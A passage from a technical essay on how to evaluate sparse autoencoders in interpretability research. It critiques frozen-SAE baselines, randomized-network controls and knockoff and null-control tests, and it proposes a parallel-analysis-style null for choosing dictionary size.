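Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with baselines 30 times, across two models, three layers and two designs. The trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. With only three runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the two are equal. The paper nevertheless concludes that the baselines match trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The 0.69 is from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and neither baseline comes close to the trained SAE on both probing and editing.

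The probing result is still damaging. Guessing would score 0.50. With one latent, the fully trained SAE beats that by 0.22, the SAE with a frozen decoder by 0.19, and the one with a frozen encoder by 0.14. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the frozen SAEs' scores to the size of the dictionary. The probe picks the best of tens of thousands of latents, and some will separate two groups of texts by luck. Parallel analysis corrects the same kind of error in eigenvalues.

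The editing scores need a different correction, because an edit that does nothing leaves every other attribute alone and so earns about half the points. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing at probing, but it still scored 0.485 at editing. The fully trained SAE on that layer scored only 0.527, so the test could hardly distinguish it from an SAE that did not work. The scores on layer 12 of Gemma are more informative. There the frozen decoder scored only 0.05 above one half, while the trained SAE scored 0.22 above it.

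### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The argument depends heavily on the soft-frozen SAE, which had the best interpretation and editing scores of the three baselines. But this SAE is only partly random. Its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so up to 36% of the direction's squared length can be learned. A latent can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any feature, wherever it started. By comparison, a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with a given feature.

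Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance that any soft-frozen latent can point exactly at a given feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵, but a latent can be useful without pointing exactly at a feature. If four latents are each 0.6 times the feature's direction plus 0.8 times their own random starting direction, their sum has a similarity of 0.83 with the feature, because the random parts partly cancel. An SAE with 160 active latents has many opportunities to combine latents this way.

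Their own experiment with stricter limits shows how much the permitted movement matters. The last row of this table is a frozen decoder that started from the same kind of random directions. (The frozen decoder in the earlier table started from directions drawn to match the covariance of the activations, which raised its explained variance from 43% to 57%. It therefore had some information about the data from the outset.)

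| Minimum similarity to start | Largest turn | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | None set | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 73% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 69% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 43% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Letting the directions turn by 18 degrees raises explained variance from 43% to 69% and the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68. So the small learned part of each direction accounts for much of the soft-frozen SAE's performance, and it is better to describe this SAE as partly trained than as random. Probing doesn't show the same pattern, presumably because it uses only activations.

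For the same reason, freezing the decoder is a weak control for interpretation and probing. Both frozen-decoder versions have a fully trained encoder, which can learn to detect meaningful patterns regardless of each latent's decoder direction. The frozen encoder is the fairer comparison, and most of its latents fail the interpretation test that trained latents pass. Only about 30% of them scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90 and guessing would score 0.5.

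Soft-frozen SAEs should also fail a test of replication across seeds. Suppose that two runs each turn a latent as far toward the same feature as the soft-frozen limit allows. Each latent then has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, but the latents' random starts are nearly perpendicular, so their similarity to each other is only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The usual threshold is 0.7, and most latents in the more stable of Lim and colleagues' SAEs passed it. Those latents must have moved much further from their starts than the soft-frozen limit allows, and in a direction that depended on the data.

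The baselines do show that an SAE can score well after little training. After 5% of training, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, against 86% at the end, although most of its decoder directions had barely moved. This fits the earlier finding that evaluation scores converge long before latents do. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each measure separately. They describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of SAEs.

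### Networks that have learned nothing

Thomas Heap, Tim Lawson and colleagues randomized the language model's weights instead of the SAE's, then trained SAEs on the model's activations (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, 2025). The resulting latents got about the same automated interpretability scores as those from trained models.

A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for "river," and a language model can easily describe it. The latent detects something real in the text, but the network hasn't learned anything about rivers. Interpretable latents alone therefore don't show that a network acquired the corresponding concepts in training. This doesn't mean that latents from trained networks are meaningless.

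Freezing parts of an SAE and randomizing the network test different claims. Freezing parts of an SAE, while still giving it activations from a trained network, tests whether a score depends on what the SAE learned. Randomizing the network, while still using real text and an ordinary SAE, tests whether the score depends on what the network learned. A fully trained SAE could beat the frozen ones by finding patterns in the text that a random network would also preserve.

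### Testing latents one at a time

Among 32,000 latents, many will correlate with sentiment by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, deals with this by giving each latent a knockoff, an artificial variable that has the same covariances with the other latents but no additional information about the labels. A latent that is really related to sentiment should predict it better than its knockoff does.

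Enkhbayar took the 512 latents with the highest average activation in an SAE on Pythia-70M and recorded them on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. A classifier then predicted whether each sentence was positive from all 512 latents and their 512 knockoffs. For each latent j, the test statistic is

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

where βⱼ is the classifier's weight on the latent and β̃ⱼ its weight on the knockoff. For a latent with no connection to sentiment, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore indicates how many of the large positive ones are flukes. The procedure selects latents with W at or above the smallest threshold t for which

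(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

so that on average at most about 10% of the selected latents should be false discoveries. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents reached it. At most 11 can have had a W of −0.158 or less, because a twelfth would have raised the ratio to 13/129, or 0.101.

Enkhbayar infers that about 75% of the latents examined are noise or spurious correlations, but the test doesn't support that. A latent that reliably detects French would fail because French is unrelated to sentiment. A latent that duplicates another may fail too, since one of them is enough for the classifier. The 10% guarantee also assumes that the knockoffs match the distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell curve, but SAE latents are often exactly zero and never negative, so the real error rate could be different.

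*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) examines what beating a random control shows about a latent. The study trained TopK SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. For each latent, it found the next token whose frequency rose by the largest factor when the latent was active. The latent passed if that token was more than four times as common as usual. The study then tried four controls per layer: a random direction, a real decoder direction with its entries shuffled, the same direction with noise added, and a latent that was almost never active.

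All 16 controls failed, scoring no higher than 1.2, while the real latents behind the shuffled and noisy controls scored between 137 and 187. But the paper acknowledges that this set of controls "tests little."

A harder test is whether the latent affects what the model does. The researchers took the 150 latents per layer that had passed by the widest margin, removed each latent's contribution from the activations, and checked whether the model got worse at predicting that latent's word in particular. They compared each latent with others from the same layer that were active about as often and as strongly. Of the 405 latents they could evaluate, 45% had the expected effect, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls.

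These results support SAEs more strongly than the scores in the frozen-SAE study, because a gap of 45% to 0.5% is hard to attribute to luck. They also show that a latent can pass the word test by a wide margin without having the effect its label suggests. Some of the 55% that failed may have effects that the removal test missed. When the researchers instead activated latents where they were normally inactive, 65% promoted their word, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. To check the removal test, the researchers also applied it to directions that should certainly affect the word. On Pythia-160M, it detected 90% of these directions, and 40% of the latents passed it. On Pythia-410M, removing these directions often had the wrong effect, so the test is harder to trust there.

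Running the removal test on the frozen encoder would be useful. If its more interpretable latents passed at roughly the same rate as a trained encoder's, the test would be less convincing.

### What a parallel analysis for SAEs would need

Parallel analysis relies on random data without factors. An SAE version would need data that resemble real activations in every respect except the structure being tested, in which each activation is a sum of a few features from a large set. Each of the controls above meets part of this requirement. Knockoffs preserve covariances, but they test a latent's connection to a label after the SAE has been trained. Randomized networks change the covariances along with everything else. The null-controls study uses random data with matched covariances, but it tests whether two networks represent things the same way and does not examine SAEs.

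The simplest suitable data would be random vectors from a Gaussian distribution with the same means and covariances as the activations. Such vectors have no preferred axes beyond those set by the covariances, so they contain no sparse features to find. Matching the covariances is essential because in some models a few principal components account for nearly all the variance, which could let an SAE reconstruct even featureless data well.

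Rotating the real activations would not work as a substitute, even if the rotation preserved their covariances. A rotation changes each feature's direction but not its sparsity, so an SAE would still find the rotated features.

The trainer would have to repeat the comparison at each width and L0, since a wider dictionary or more active latents will improve reconstruction on random data too. Each time, the trainer would train one group of SAEs on real activations and another on an equal number of random vectors, then compare the groups on explained variance and on how many latents reappear when the seed changes. Extra width would be justified only while it helped more on the real activations than on the random vectors.

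Such vectors don't correspond to any text, so they can't be used for automated interpretation or probing. For those tests, one could replace each activation with the average for its token plus random variation, chosen so that the data have the original covariances. An SAE could still find latents for individual words in these data, but not for anything that depends on context. If interpretation scores were as high on these data as on real activations, they would be evidence only that the SAE had learned to recognize words.

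Both kinds of data would share a weakness with parallel analysis. Once an SAE has found a few thousand real features, doing better on real activations than on featureless data is no longer a reason to add more latents. The next eigenvalue sufficiency test corrects this weakness in parallel analysis, and a similar correction is possible here. The trainer could generate data by taking the current SAE's reconstructions and adding random noise with the same covariances as its residual, and then train a wider SAE separately on these data and on the real activations. If the wider SAE improved by the same amount on both, its extra latents would probably be splitting features that the narrower one already had.

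This would at least double the compute needed for training, and it would not find a true number of features. With billions of tokens, even a trivial difference between real and simulated activations would be statistically significant, so the trainer would still have to decide how large an advantage justifies a wider dictionary.
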